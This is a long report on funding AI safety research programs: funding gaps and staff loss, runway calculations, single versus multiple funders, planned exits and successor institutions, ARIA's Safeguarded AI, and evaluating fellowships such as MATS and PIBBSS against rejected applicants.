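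### What a gap does to laboratory staff

Nobody has followed safety researchers through a funding gap and compared them with similar people who kept their grants. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) did this for American health research in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*. They studied the R01, a large NIH grant that often pays for a laboratory's staff. They used university payment records to identify who worked on each grant, and tax and earnings records to find where those people worked afterwards.

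The study used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in employment among staff whose laboratory had a funding interruption of more than 30 days with the change among staff whose funding continued. If employment would otherwise have changed similarly in both groups, the difference between the changes is the effect of the interruption. This method accounts for lasting differences between the groups, such as one having better laboratories, but not for problems that arose at the same time as the interruption, such as a laboratory head falling ill.

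In laboratories with a single R01 grant, a funding interruption raised the probability that a staff member was not working in the United States by 40%, from about 7.5% to about 10.5%. Tham and colleagues used census and publication data to trace the additional people. About half seem to have left the country permanently, and they were 90% less likely to publish.

Laboratories with several grants could protect their staff by paying them from another grant when one was interrupted. This is the best available evidence that a second source of money helps a research group keep its people. Across the whole sample, interruptions accounted for only about 5% of the cases in which people were not working in the United States.

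The effect on an unpopular safety agenda could be larger. Tham and colleagues counted people who stopped working in the country, but a safety agenda also loses a researcher who takes a well-paid job at an AI company the following week. In a community of 40, the study's three percentage points would be about one person, while several others might change jobs without being counted. On the other hand, some safety researchers are committed enough to an agenda to work unpaid for a while, which a laboratory technician is less likely to do.

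Public funding has since become less reliable too. ITIF's *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025) reports that NIH awarded 24% fewer R01 grants in 2025, about 1,300 fewer than expected. Safety researchers who move from philanthropic to government money would be less vulnerable to a philanthropic funder leaving but more vulnerable to government cuts.

### Eight months to find another funder

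Runway is the number of months a group can pay its costs from reserves and secured income. Suppose a research group spends $100,000 a month, gets 75% of that from one funder, and has $600,000 in reserve. If the main funder leaves, the other funders still provide $25,000 a month, so the group has to take $75,000 a month from its reserves:

$600,000 ÷ ($100,000 − $25,000) = 8 months

With the same reserves, a group that lost half its income would last a year, and one that lost a quarter would last two.

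Eight months of funding may run out before a new grant arrives. If the funder had left on 1 May 2026, the group would have just missed the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, which closed on 22 April and led to recommendations published on 30 September. If the next round kept the same dates, the group would get an answer about nine months after its money ran out. Schmidt Sciences had a call open until 17 May, but the group would have had about two weeks to write a proposal and might still have been waiting for an answer in November.

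Faster grants tend to be small. BlueDot can approve $20,000 within days, but that would cover this group's costs for less than a week. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also makes faster grants between rounds, typically up to $400,000, which would help a lot if the group could get one.

The calculation also overstates the usable reserves. If the group wants to keep $200,000 to pay staff during a notice period, it has a little over five months. If the main funder has collapsed as FTX did, and $300,000 of the reserves came from its last grant, the group may have to plan for only four.

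A late renewal draws on the same reserves. If the main funder pays three months late and doesn't make up the difference, the group spends $225,000 and has $375,000 left, enough to cover five months of another disruption instead of eight. Two ordinary delays can leave a group badly exposed even though no funder has decided to stop supporting it.

Researchers will also start to leave before the money runs out. Someone with a family and eight months of secure pay has good reason to start applying for jobs in the first month. Those who can most easily find other work will often go first, and they may be the ones whose reputations would have helped attract a new funder.

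### One large funder or several

Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, would rather see a second organisation as large as Coefficient Giving than see Coefficient double in size, even though the total money would be the same.

Lewars's main reason is that a charity's survival can now depend on a single programme officer's uncertain judgement. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. A second large funder could rescue a good group that the first had misjudged, and would still be there if the first lost its money or its reputation. One organisation is also unlikely to be equally good at assessing grants of $100,000 and $100 million, because they need different amounts of checking and tolerance for risk.

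Coefficient Giving acknowledged in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it had been slow to recognise the growing value of technical safety research, and said it was glad that a smaller fund had been supporting such work independently. It also said that many of its best grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source.

Such limits can double the loss when a smaller donor leaves. If a group lets its largest funder match but not exceed what everyone else gives, each new dollar from another donor brings in a second one from the largest funder. But if a small donor withdraws $200,000, the group would also have to give up $200,000 from the largest funder to keep to its rule.

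Lewars also raises objections to his view. Experienced grantmakers are rare, so a new foundation might hire them away from an existing one. If it hired beginners instead, it would probably make worse grants for several years. When a field has several funders, they also have to spend time sharing information, or they may pay for the same project twice.

The argument from cost is weaker than it seems. By Manifund's estimates for 2026, Coefficient will give about $13 million per staff member working on AI, and Manifund about $4 million. But the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to give about $40 million with roughly one person. The differences probably reflect grant size and how closely each funder examines its grants more than the size of the organisation.

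A more serious worry is that having more funders makes it easier for a harmful project to find support. If each of 15 funders independently has a 5% chance of mistakenly backing a particular dangerous project, there is a 54% chance that at least one will. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic funder decides for everyone.

Lewars replies that there would be fewer than 15 large funders, who could warn each other about dangerous proposals, and that a single funder can make harmful mistakes with nobody to correct them. Warnings would help when a project is obviously dangerous once someone points out the problem, but they would help less when well-informed people disagree about whether it is dangerous.

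By the same arithmetic, having more funders helps an unpopular agenda that deserves a chance. If each funder has a 10% chance of supporting it, a single funder will usually reject it, but at least one of five will support it 41% of the time. Lewars acknowledges that he has an interest in the outcome, since he runs an advisory firm and a small fund. But his argument fits the sharp split over PIBBSS among the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators.

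All these calculations assume that funders judge independently. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, and donors who follow its advice add money but little independent judgment. New foundations that hire from the same small circle would have a similar problem. An agenda that Coefficient has rejected needs a funder who might reach a different conclusion from the same evidence.

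How much risk to accept in return depends on the agenda. If agent foundations turns out to be a dead end, an overoptimistic funder will mostly have wasted money and some researchers' time. But if research could also make AI systems more capable, one funder's mistake could harm people who had no say in the grant, so the case for letting each funder decide alone is much weaker.

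## Preparing for the end of the program's money

A founder can't stop another funder from collapsing, but it can decide how its own funding will end. Kibbe (2017), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, interviewed 19 people who had experience of a foundation leaving a field or a group of grantees. Nearly all of them advised funders to plan the exit before making the first grant, but virtually none of the funders among them had done so.

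In one of Kibbe's cases, a foundation's board had approved an initiative for five years, but the staff believed it would last ten, and grantees heard conflicting accounts. The board declined to renew after the fifth year, and only two of the ten grantees could continue their work as planned. Publishing the end date would have cost the foundation no money and given the other eight several years to look for funding, though some might still not have found any.

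### What to arrange in the first year

The founder can settle six things in a few pages before the first recruit arrives:

- an end date that the board has approved and the program publishes
- a reserve that can pay only for notice periods and closure, so that nobody spends it on one more cohort
- notice of at least two years for organisations and one year for individual researchers
- a final grant with few conditions
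- the sum the founder will pay in each year, falling towards the end
- a named organisation, and a person in it, who has agreed to consider taking over each part of the work

The two-year notice period comes from Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Making a Graceful Exit*, which estimates that an organisation often needs two years or more to replace lost funding or restructure. One year gives a researcher time to apply through a full round of university hiring.

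In Kibbe's cases, final grants worked best when they were generous and the grantees chose how to use them. Paying for fundraising help at the end usually failed. One foundation hired consultants for the organisations it would stop funding, most of which it had created, but its staff thought none of them had got much from the help. Another foundation had more success when it brought new donors to the work. A founder should therefore start introducing researchers to other funders in the first year or two.

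The founder's own staff also have to stay until the last grant ends. Bridgespan (2016) describes a foundation that moved its staff to new subjects too early and left grantees' calls and emails unanswered. A funder should say plainly in writing when a grant is the last one, as the Hewlett Foundation tries to do, because a grantee who still hopes for a renewal will put off looking for other funding.

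### An example schedule

Suppose a program employs ten researchers at a full cost of $200,000 each, or $2 million a year. The founder pays the whole cost for three years, then 75%, 50% and 25% of it over the next three.

| Year | Founder pays | Other income needed | If nobody has promised that income six months before the year starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | $2m | None | – |
| 4 | $1.5m | $0.5m | Stop hiring, and ask the funders who refused for their reasons |
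| 5 | $1m | $1m | Reduce the team to the number that promised income can pay |
| 6 | $0.5m | $1.5m | Move the remaining researchers to other organisations, or start to close |
| 7 | Nothing | $2m | Close, using the reserve for notice pay |

If raising money takes two years, the program has to start asking for the first $500,000 at the beginning of year two, when its recruits will have worked on the agenda for one year. Newcomers often need longer than that to start publishing, so the first outside funder will have few results to judge. The money will probably have to come from someone who already knows the recruits, such as a university department willing to take over two salaries.

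Under the gradual reduction, the founder spends $9 million in total. The same sum could instead pay all ten researchers for four and a half years, with nothing afterward. If no outside money arrives, either plan pays for 45 researcher-years, so the gradual reduction gives people longer to find other jobs without reducing the total paid research time. If outside income reaches $500,000 and never grows, the program can keep all ten researchers in year four, seven in year five, five in year six and two after that.

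A founder who covers every shortfall is not keeping to a schedule for ending its funding, and other funders will soon notice. But refusing to cover any shortfall could end a sound program because another funder decided three months late. A reasonable rule is to cover a gap only when another funder has promised in writing to pay the money by a specific date.

Three years of full funding is short by the standards of older fields. The US National Science Foundation's call for proposals for university centres that work with industry, *Gen-4 Engineering Research Centers (ERC)*, allows each centre up to $6 million a year in years three to eight, then $4 million in year nine and $2.6 million in year ten. A founder with enough money for twelve years could follow this example by paying in full for nine and keeping the same three steps at the end.

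*Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers* (Williams and Lewis, 2010) surveyed the directors of 33 centres whose NSF funding had ended after ten or eleven years. Of the 33 centres, 27 were still operating. More than 80% had less money than before, and 62% had fewer professors. NSF had typically supplied only a third to a half of a centre's income, so these centres had a much smaller share of their income to replace than a program whose founder pays for everything.

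All the centres that closed came from the first four groups NSF funded. Most of the early centres spent their last years applying for another NSF award, which few of them won. Later centres started planning for independence sooner, partly because NSF began to require a business plan at the sixth-year renewal. Planning sooner may well have helped them stay open, although the early centres had also had more years to close.

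### What each successor wants

Whitaker persuaded universities to take over professors' posts, and another government agency took over ARPA's laboratories. Researchers with an unpopular agenda, such as a team working out which limits an AI system must obey before it can safely run a power grid, may have to consider several kinds of successor to their program. Each will want something different from them.

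| Successor | What it asks for | What the team could end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| University | Papers, teaching and students | Proving theorems about a grid simple enough to fit in a paper |
| Government | A use that officials can explain to the public | Building a forecasting aid for people who run the grid |
| Company | A product that customers will buy soon | Verifying ordinary grid software that contains no AI |
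| Another philanthropy | A reason to pay for this team when somebody else already does | Adding projects on whatever that donor cares about most |
| AI lab | Relevance to the models it is building | Turning proofs about grids into exercises for training a model |

All of this could be good work. But a team that did any of it full time would have stopped asking its original question.

Universities are the steadiest employers on the list. ERC Association's *Life After NSF*, a guide for centre directors, reports that universities typically give a former centre between $50,000 and $1 million a year. For the ten-person program above, that would pay for between a quarter of one researcher and five researchers. The guide advises directors to ask for permanent support in years four to six of a ten-year grant, while the university is still excited about the centre, and to get any agreement in writing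 because verbal ones are easily misunderstood. Even a very good agreement may not be secure. The University of Maryland's centre won its own line in the state budget, yet it has often taken a larger share of cuts than the university's ordinary departments.

Universities also seem more willing to keep a centre if they value its courses. A dean has little reason to save an agenda that has never produced a course, so Iliad's public teaching materials could eventually help mathematical alignment researchers find jobs as well as students.

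A government agency can pay for basic research for decades, as NSF has done in materials science, but an agency with a practical job will want research that helps with that job. For example, Timaeus's joint project with the UK AI Security Institute on memorised test answers could produce something useful for the institute's work on testing models. The agenda's more important question is whether researchers can use the same mathematics to find out what a model is trying to achieve, but that is harder to put in an agency's annual plan.

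The NSF centres provide the best evidence of what happens when companies pay. Most of the centres told Williams and Lewis that they did more short-term, applied projects as they came to rely on industry, and directors considered basic research one of the activities most at risk. In their experience, companies valued long-term research but were generally unwilling to pay for it.

One verification group has already moved towards industry. Theorem was a research nonprofit when Coefficient Giving supported it, and is now a start-up that develops ways to prove AI-written code correct. Companies have an obvious reason to buy that, but it is much less clear who would buy a careful definition of harm.

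Another philanthropy may be the only successor willing to pay for the original question, but the founding funder's prominence can deter it. One funder told Kibbe that its central place in a field had made it harder to attract others, who saw how involved it already was. Researchers therefore need to show a new donor what specifically its money would add, such as a second team that tests the first team's assumptions. If they instead invent a project to match the donor's interests, they will probably drop it when that grant ends.

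AI labs have the most money and computing power, and their researchers can try a method on the newest models. But the labs can also hire the agenda's best people one at a time without adopting the agenda. A theory with no implications for current models will have trouble getting the labs' attention, which is a serious problem for agent foundations.

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, might suit some guarantee-based research better than any of these. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded it with the AI safety researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI to start it. They want to define safety exactly and then design systems that provably meet the definition, as cryptographers did for secret messages. That is closer to the original aim of guaranteed safe AI than most cybersecurity work is. However,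 RESI has not yet chosen the topics and leaders of its working groups, and its founders may be more interested in cryptographic methods than in modeling physical systems.

A founder can reduce its successors' influence on the research by ending its funding for different parts of the program at different times. Companies and agencies will often pay for tools and demonstrations first, so the founder can stop funding those in year four and keep its last $500,000 for theory that nobody else wants yet. Many founders would be tempted to spend the last of the money on demonstrations instead, because they make a final report more impressive.

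### Caps and matching offers

A cap limits the share of a group's income that can come from one funder. If the cap is a fraction *s*, then:

largest funder's maximum = everyone else's money × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*)

If the largest funder's share of total funding is capped at 50%, it can give up to one dollar for each dollar from others. With a 75% cap it can give up to three dollars, and with a 25% cap about 33 cents.

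Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want to get less than 50% of their funding from any single source, which can create what Coefficient Giving calls an implicit match. It has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find more donors.

These offers can persuade a donor who already likes the work and wants the money to go further. The extra dollar is a gain only if the first funder would otherwise have kept it or spent it on something less useful. Coefficient's strongest argument for several funders also concerns policy groups, whose influence depends partly on who pays them. A right-of-centre group, for example, gains from having a recognisably right-of-centre donor. The source of funding doesn't affect whether a theorem is true, so for a theoretical agenda the main benefit of a second funder is that the work can survive losing the first.

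If the founder treats the percentages in the schedule above as caps, a shortfall in outside income can also shrink the founder's contribution. Suppose outside income is stuck at $500,000 in year six. If the founder has promised a fixed $500,000, the program has $1 million and can keep five researchers. If the founder has promised no more than 25% of the total, the founder can add only about $167,000, and the program can keep three. A founder should therefore promise fixed sums and treat the percentages as targets.

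If no second funder likes the agenda, a matching offer brings in no money, and a strict cap would close the program at once. The program needs a longer commitment from its existing funder, and it needs to know why others refused. If five funders read the work and doubt the same assumption, the founder should take that seriously. But if none of them had anyone who could read the mathematics, the founder can learn very little about the agenda from their refusals.

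A departing funder can also set up a new fund whose trustees decide what to support. The Center for Effective Philanthropy gives two examples: the Kellogg Foundation created Fondo Baobá when it left Brazil in 2011, and the MacArthur Foundation set up Acento in Mexico in 2020. Both funds received generous grants for several years. A similar fund for a safety agenda would still spend one donor's money, but its trustees could keep supporting the work after the donor lost interest.

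Matching grants can also make a funder's exit worse. As Giving Compass points out, a grantee may have used the departing funder's money to qualify for another funder's match, so it could lose both. The second funder can prevent this by relaxing its matching requirement for a year or two.

### ARIA after 2027

Safeguarded AI has a clear end date, and its researchers have about a year left, but it is less clear what will happen to its tools. In its May 2026 thesis, ARIA was still trying to answer questions about maintenance, documentation, standards, governance and a community of contributors.

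ARIA requires the platform teams to release software under two permissive licences, MIT and Apache 2, and other material under a licence that allows reuse with credit. Teams with patents must promise not to use them aggressively. Anyone can therefore legally continue the work without asking permission, but the licences don't fund bug fixes or user support.

ARIA planned to start the platform projects in early June 2025 and to fund the underlying software for 27 months and the user interfaces for 30. If the projects started on time and get no extension, the software teams will finish in early September 2027 and the interface teams in early December. The cybersecurity teams work until the end of November, so any that rely on the platform could spend their last three months without the people who built its underlying software.

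ARIA's open call won't pay for upkeep, because ARIA excludes projects that only build tools. For illustration, three engineers at £150,000 each per year would cost £2.25 million over five years, less than ARIA expected to pay one cybersecurity team. AI agents could do much of the routine work, but someone would still have to decide which changes to accept.

ARIA (2025) hopes that AI labs will be among the users of its tools. During training, a proof checker can check whether a model's answer is correct in every case, and it is much harder to cheat than an ordinary set of tests. Labs that trained models with ARIA's tools would produce models that are better at using them. However, the licences let a lab copy the tools into a private system and contribute nothing back. Getting better at proofs also makes a model more capable, whether or not anyone uses the proofs to limit what AI systems do.

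ARIA hopes the cybersecurity projects will find commercial use. Teams keep ownership of the software they build, and ARIA offers introductions to customers and investors and may give extra money to a team that is close to deployment. If a team has taken no steps towards selling or deploying its system within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may give the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the code. The specifications and proofs must be public in any case. These terms are a sensible way to keep useful software from disappearing, but they do little for the theorists, who have no product to sell.

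Replacing funds often takes two years, so the best time to look for the theorists' next employers was around the end of 2025. By spring 2027, ARIA could still name an organisation to maintain the platform and agree to pay for the first few years of that work before committing the remaining money elsewhere.

### When to close, and how

Closing a program without a successor is right if its agenda has failed a test that the founder set in advance, if researchers elsewhere are now doing the work, or if the only available successors want to do something else entirely. It can also be right when the program has answered its question. Running out of money is a weaker reason, because good work can lose its funder through bad luck.

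Founders tend to stay too long with organisations they helped to create. One funder told Kibbe that it had often continued as the last donor when it should have stopped. Another couldn't plan its exit until it decided whether it wanted other funders to take over or simply to finish. A founder who can't decide will probably ask researchers to raise money for a future the founder no longer believes in.

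An orderly closure takes about a year. The program first stops recruiting and tells everyone when their salary will end. Doctoral students need money until they graduate, even if the program ends first, because they can't easily change topic halfway through. Other researchers need time to write up their work and apply for jobs while they are still being paid.

The researchers should write an account of what they tried, including the definitions that turned out to be useless and the proofs that didn't work. Few journals will publish this, but it may be the most valuable thing they leave behind. Much of MIRI's private research doesn't help outsiders, because they can't learn from failed attempts they have never seen. If some results are too dangerous to publish, the program has to name someone who will keep them and decide who may read them.

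The program should put its data and code in a public archive that doesn't depend on its website, with a licence, instructions and a copy of the software versions needed to run them. Before the last engineer leaves, someone who hasn't worked on the program should test the archive by trying to reproduce one main result. The program should also publish a contact for each part of the work, so that someone who returns to the question in ten years can ask a person who remembers why the first attempt stopped.

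## Measuring what the program changed

When a program ends, its staff can easily count the people it trained, the papers they wrote and the alumni who still work on the agenda. But a funder deciding whether to pay for another program needs to know how many of those alumni would have worked on the agenda without the program. Nobody can observe that, so an evaluator has to estimate it from similar people who didn't take part.

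### Why the usual numbers mislead

ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, has supported more than 200 people. Its web page *Alumni outcomes* presents testimonials from 12 fellows and names 27 alumni in relevant jobs, but a reader learns little about the other 170 or so. Satisfaction scores are also weak evidence. Pivotal, a research fellowship with 129 alumni, reports an average quality rating of 8.8 out of 10, but warns that such scores are easy to game and don't measure research impact.

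Finding out where alumni work is more useful, but many don't answer surveys. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 of them, or 46%, replied. Of those, 78% were working on alignment. The share for all alumni of those programs would be 36% if nobody who didn't reply worked on alignment, and 90% if they all did.

Even a complete count would not show what MATS caused. Thirty percent of respondents said they would have taken part without any stipend, and people that eager might well have found another way into the field. MATS also asked about publications, and 78% said theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. "Possibly" is a very weak claim, and few people can reliably say what they would have done otherwise.

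A second survey in 2025 drew 123 replies. MATS treats the results as an upper bound, because successful alumni are more likely to reply. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* instead uses the profiles of more than 600 people from nine fellowships, including PIBBSS. It reports that about 80% still worked in AI safety, although this figure is preliminary. More than 10% had gone on to another fellowship, so two programs can count the same person as a success.

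### An evaluation, in order

The evaluation has to start before the first cohort does, because nobody can reliably reconstruct later what applicants intended or who almost got in.

1. Ask every applicant what they do now, what they expect to be doing in two years if the program rejects them, and whether the evaluator may follow their career. Keep the answers from the people who choose the fellows, or applicants will exaggerate their commitment.
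2. On the day of the decision, save all the scores and list the near-misses, meaning the highest-ranked applicants who didn't get a place.
3. Look up both groups after two years and again after five. Use public records first, and contact only the people they don't cover. Fellows who drop out still count as admitted.
4. Give outside experts work from both groups, with names and funders removed. Ask them whether it addresses the agenda's questions and how good it is.
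5. Separate people who are new to AI safety from people who moved to the agenda from other safety work.

The list of near-misses has to be settled early because the choice of comparison group can reverse the result. *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals* (Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar, 2009) studied applications to two research funders. Successful applicants did better on average than all the rejected ones, but had a lower citation impact than the most eminent rejected applicants.

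Applicants who narrowly miss a place are a good comparison group because luck often decides who gets the last few places. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes an Australian analysis in which 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out with different reviewers. A program could go further and fill its last places by lottery among applicants it considers equally good. The Health Research Council of New Zealand uses a lottery for one of its schemes after reviewers have screened the proposals, and applicants to that scheme favour the lottery by about two to one.

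### A worked example

Suppose a program costs $500,000 and admits 20 people. Two years later, 8 of them work on the agenda, which is a cost of $62,500 per researcher. But 3 of the 20 applicants the program narrowly rejected also work on it. If 3 of the fellows would likewise have done so without the program, it added 5 researchers, at a cost of $100,000 each.

In percentages, 40% of the fellows and 15% of the near-misses work on the agenda, a difference of 25 points. The usual approximate 95% interval is:

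0.25 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 20 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 20) = 0.25 ± 0.27

We can conclude little from one cohort, because the interval runs from about −2 to 52 points. At the lower end the program added nobody, and at the upper end it added about ten researchers for less than $50,000 each.

Three cohorts with the same percentages would narrow the interval to 10 to 40 points, or about $62,000 to $260,000 per added researcher. An evaluator needs nearly 50 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 25 points. PIBBSS had 50 fellows in its first three cohorts, so it could have collected large enough groups by 2024.

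The other people in the two groups matter too. Suppose they ended up as follows:

| Two years later | 20 admitted | 20 near-misses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the agenda | 8 | 3 | +5 |
| Do other AI safety work | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| Work outside AI safety | 6 | 8 | −2 |

The agenda gained five researchers, but AI safety gained only two, at a cost of $250,000 each. The other three would have done different safety work. Moving them may still have been worthwhile if the agenda had ten researchers and their old area had hundreds, but the funder shouldn't describe it as growth of the field. The two people from outside AI safety may also have left useful work, such as vaccine research. Myers's estimate of what it costs to change a scientist's topic doesn't include the value of the research the scientist stops doing.

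Competition for jobs can also distort the comparison. If a fellow and a near-miss apply for the same post, and the fellow gets it because of the program, the evaluator will count an extra researcher even though the number of people working on the agenda hasn't changed.

Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed admission measures the program's effect on borderline applicants better than its effect on the best ones. Three exceptional fellows might do most of a cohort's valuable work, with no similar rejected applicants to compare them to. The program may have helped these fellows the most, or they may have been the most likely to succeed without it. Knowing what they planned to do when they applied would help show which is true, as would asking their mentors what the program changed.

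### What research funders have found

Several studies of research grants have used rejected applicants in this way. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) used a regression discontinuity design to study a Dutch grant of €250,000 for recent PhDs. This design compares applicants just above and just below a cut-off score and attributes a sudden jump in outcomes between the two groups to the grant.

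Among applicants who narrowly won the grant, 26% later won a mid-career grant and 28% were full professors in 2018, compared with 10% and 19% of those who narrowly lost. Yet Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations. The grant changed people's careers without measurably changing their research, and a funder who counted only how many recruits still had research jobs could miss that difference.

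Part of the gap arose because fewer of the losers applied for the mid-career grant (40%, compared with 59% of the winners). In the worked example, suppose that five people in each group would have worked on the agenda without the program, but rejection drove away two of the near-misses. The program then gained three researchers among its fellows and lost two among the near-misses, so it added one in total, not the five suggested by comparing the groups. Telling near-misses how close they came, as Bol and colleagues suggest, might prevent some of this loss.

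Rejected applicants may also find help elsewhere. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007) examined applications to the US National Institutes of Health from 1980 to 2000. A postdoctoral fellowship and a standard research grant each led to about one additional paper over five years. That was an increase of about 20% for the postdocs but only 7% for the grant holders, whose awards averaged $1.7 million. Papers by unsuccessful grant applicants were no less likely to list a source of funding, so many of these applicants had probably found other money.

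An unpopular agenda has fewer alternative funders, so a grant might make more difference to it. But newcomers to AI safety can apply to many fellowships, and *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* urges organisations to direct rejected people towards other opportunities. If narrowly rejected applicants get similar training elsewhere, comparing them with participants measures the program's advantage over that training, which may be much smaller than its effect compared with no training.

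More recent evidence from Britain is consistent with the Dutch results. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, compared 408 winners of Medical Research Council awards with 406 unsuccessful finalists. They weighted the groups to match on age, earlier funding, publications and other recorded characteristics. Winners later received more research income, but the groups did not differ overall in publications or citations. Among women, winners did receive more citations than unsuccessful finalists.

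Comparing fellows only with their earlier selves would have made the program look more effective. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* found that Russian grant winners in medicine gained no more than rejected applicants. It attributes the apparent benefit in similar studies from other countries to productive young scientists maturing, as they would have without the grants.

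### A training program for a new field

The closest precedent for a safety program comes from implementation research, which studies how to get proven treatments into everyday use. An American program trained cancer researchers in this young field through two five-day summer courses and two years of mentoring. *Mentored training and its association with dissemination and implementation research output* (Jacob, Gacad and colleagues, 2020) compared the program's 55 fellows with 47 rejected applicants.

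Project staff classified the abstracts of more than 4,700 papers by topic without seeing who had written them. After applying, 36 of the 55 fellows published in the field, compared with 15 of the 47 other applicants. But 20 of the fellows and 7 of the others had already done so before applying, so the program had partly selected people who were already working on its subject.

After adjusting for earlier publications, career stage and time since application, Jacob and colleagues estimated that the fellows' odds of publishing in the field were 2.9 times as high. The 95% interval ran from 1.2 to 7.5, so the program could have had a small effect or a very large one. The estimate may also be too high because the selectors had scored applicants on their commitment to the field, which the adjustment captures only in part, and because the study left out three accepted applicants who later dropped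 out.

A similar program for mental health researchers shows why evaluators should wait more than a year to measure a program's effects. According to *Building capacity in dissemination and implementation science*, a review of such training, the estimated chance that a fellow had published in the field's main journal rose from 12% one year after training to 94% after four. The chance stayed roughly stable for applicants the program hadn't selected.

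The main AI safety fellowships, including MATS and PIBBSS, have not published any comparison between their fellows and the applicants they rejected. PIBBSS has published only its organisers' estimates of the difference it made.

AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into project teams with a mentor, paid for an outside assessment. In Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, surveys and career tracking suggest that 5–10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. AI Safety Camp gave a preliminary cost of $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher. That is far below the $100,000 in the worked example, but we can't tell how much of the difference is real without a comparison group. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, disclosed that Arb's directors had attended the camp.

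MATS is in the best position to measure its effects better. It received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 program, made about 120 offers and kept waiting lists. MATS (2026) has already analysed application data, mentors' evaluations and alumni publications from five cohorts to improve its selection. Finding out what people on the waiting lists did next would take some staff time and perhaps those people's consent, but it wouldn't disrupt any cohort.

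### Was the agenda worth pursuing?

An evaluation could show that a program added five researchers to an agenda without showing whether anyone should work on it. Adding researchers does harm if the agenda is a dead end.

Expert reviewers, the obvious judges of an agenda, are poor at predicting which research will succeed. Wang cites a survey of 105 studies that found grant review to be a weak predictor at best and biased against innovative work. Wang also reports a study of 6,873 American medical grants in which reviewers' rankings had a predictive score of 0.52. This means that, given one grant that later produced a highly cited paper and one that didn't, the first had the better ranking 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

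Wang also tested whether a lone enthusiast on a panel tends to be right, using 10,625 papers rejected by a machine-learning conference. Choosing papers by their average score led to citation ranks 7.75 percentile points higher than choosing those where one reviewer was unusually enthusiastic, which did about as well as a lottery. This is some evidence against funding an agenda because one evaluator loves it, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund sometimes does. The evidence is weak, though, because an agenda that most of the field ignores could be valuable and still get few citations.

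Experts can evaluate the work more easily after the program, since they can read the results. But in a tiny field, almost everyone who can check the work also has a stake in it. The funder could ask a specialist whether the results are correct, and ask researchers from other agendas whether the results would matter for safety.

Forecasts made in advance show whether the results should change anyone's mind. Suppose a supporter gives a 60% chance that a team will verify an AI controller on a working power network by 2030, and a sceptic gives 10%. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. The supporter scores 0.16 and the sceptic 0.81 if the team succeeds, or 0.36 and 0.01 if it fails.

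One forecast proves little, but ten would show fairly well which forecasters understood the agenda better. Forecasters also have to agree in advance on what would count as verifying a claim, which can expose vague claims before anyone spends money on them. But a team can reach every milestone in the forecasts even if its agenda has no effect on safety, so the funder should also ask how much each success would reduce the risk.

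Use by outsiders is harder to fake. *Lessons from the evaluation of the UK's NHS R&D Implementation Methods Programme*, which evaluated a British health service program for implementation research, lists 15 further projects that other funders supported, worth more than £1.3 million in total. Only about half of that money went to projects for which the program's research had been of considerable importance, so crediting the program with all of it would overstate its influence.

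Later grants are also weak evidence of merit because, as the Dutch study found, winning one grant helps people win another even when their measured output is no better. A researcher with no connection to the program using its result to solve their own problem is more convincing evidence. For a safety agenda, that problem should concern safety, so wide use of ARIA's tools on ordinary software would not be enough.

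### When failure is informative

A failed program can teach a funder a lot about an agenda, or almost nothing. Suppose a funder believes there is a 30% chance that an agenda can work. A strong program would succeed 60% of the time if the agenda can work, and never if it can't. If that program fails, the chance that the agenda can work falls to:

(0.30 × 0.40) ÷ (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70) = 15%

If the program was so short or poorly staffed that it had only a 10% chance of succeeding even with a workable agenda, its failure would lower the estimate only to 28%. A negative result is therefore informative only if the attempt was good enough to have a real chance of success. It is also more useful if the team can say which assumption failed, because other researchers may be able to do without it.

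Supporters of speculative research can reasonably argue that a program has succeeded if it shows that its agenda fails. A clear negative result saves $10 million if it keeps ten researchers, at $200,000 a year each, from spending five more years on a dead end. The saving is smaller when the agenda is unpopular, since few people would otherwise have worked on it. With two researchers, it would be $2 million, which is less than many programs cost. The argument is stronger when experts are sharply divided, as they were about guaranteed safe AI.

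Programs rarely report this kind of success about themselves, because their staff would be telling donors to stop paying them. Adam Shimi did report that none of Refine's participants had met his target, but he wasn't raising money for a second cohort. MIRI also reported failure, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had tested its private ideas fairly. ARIA dropped the second phase of its physical applications before anyone could learn whether they would work.

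A program that would claim success whatever happened also gives its funder no information, so the argument holds only for a program that said in advance what result would count against the agenda. The funder can pay an outside evaluator from the first year's budget, and the contract should let the evaluator publish the results without the program's approval. The funder should also guarantee staff several months' pay if the agenda fails its test, so that they can report the failure without immediately losing their income.
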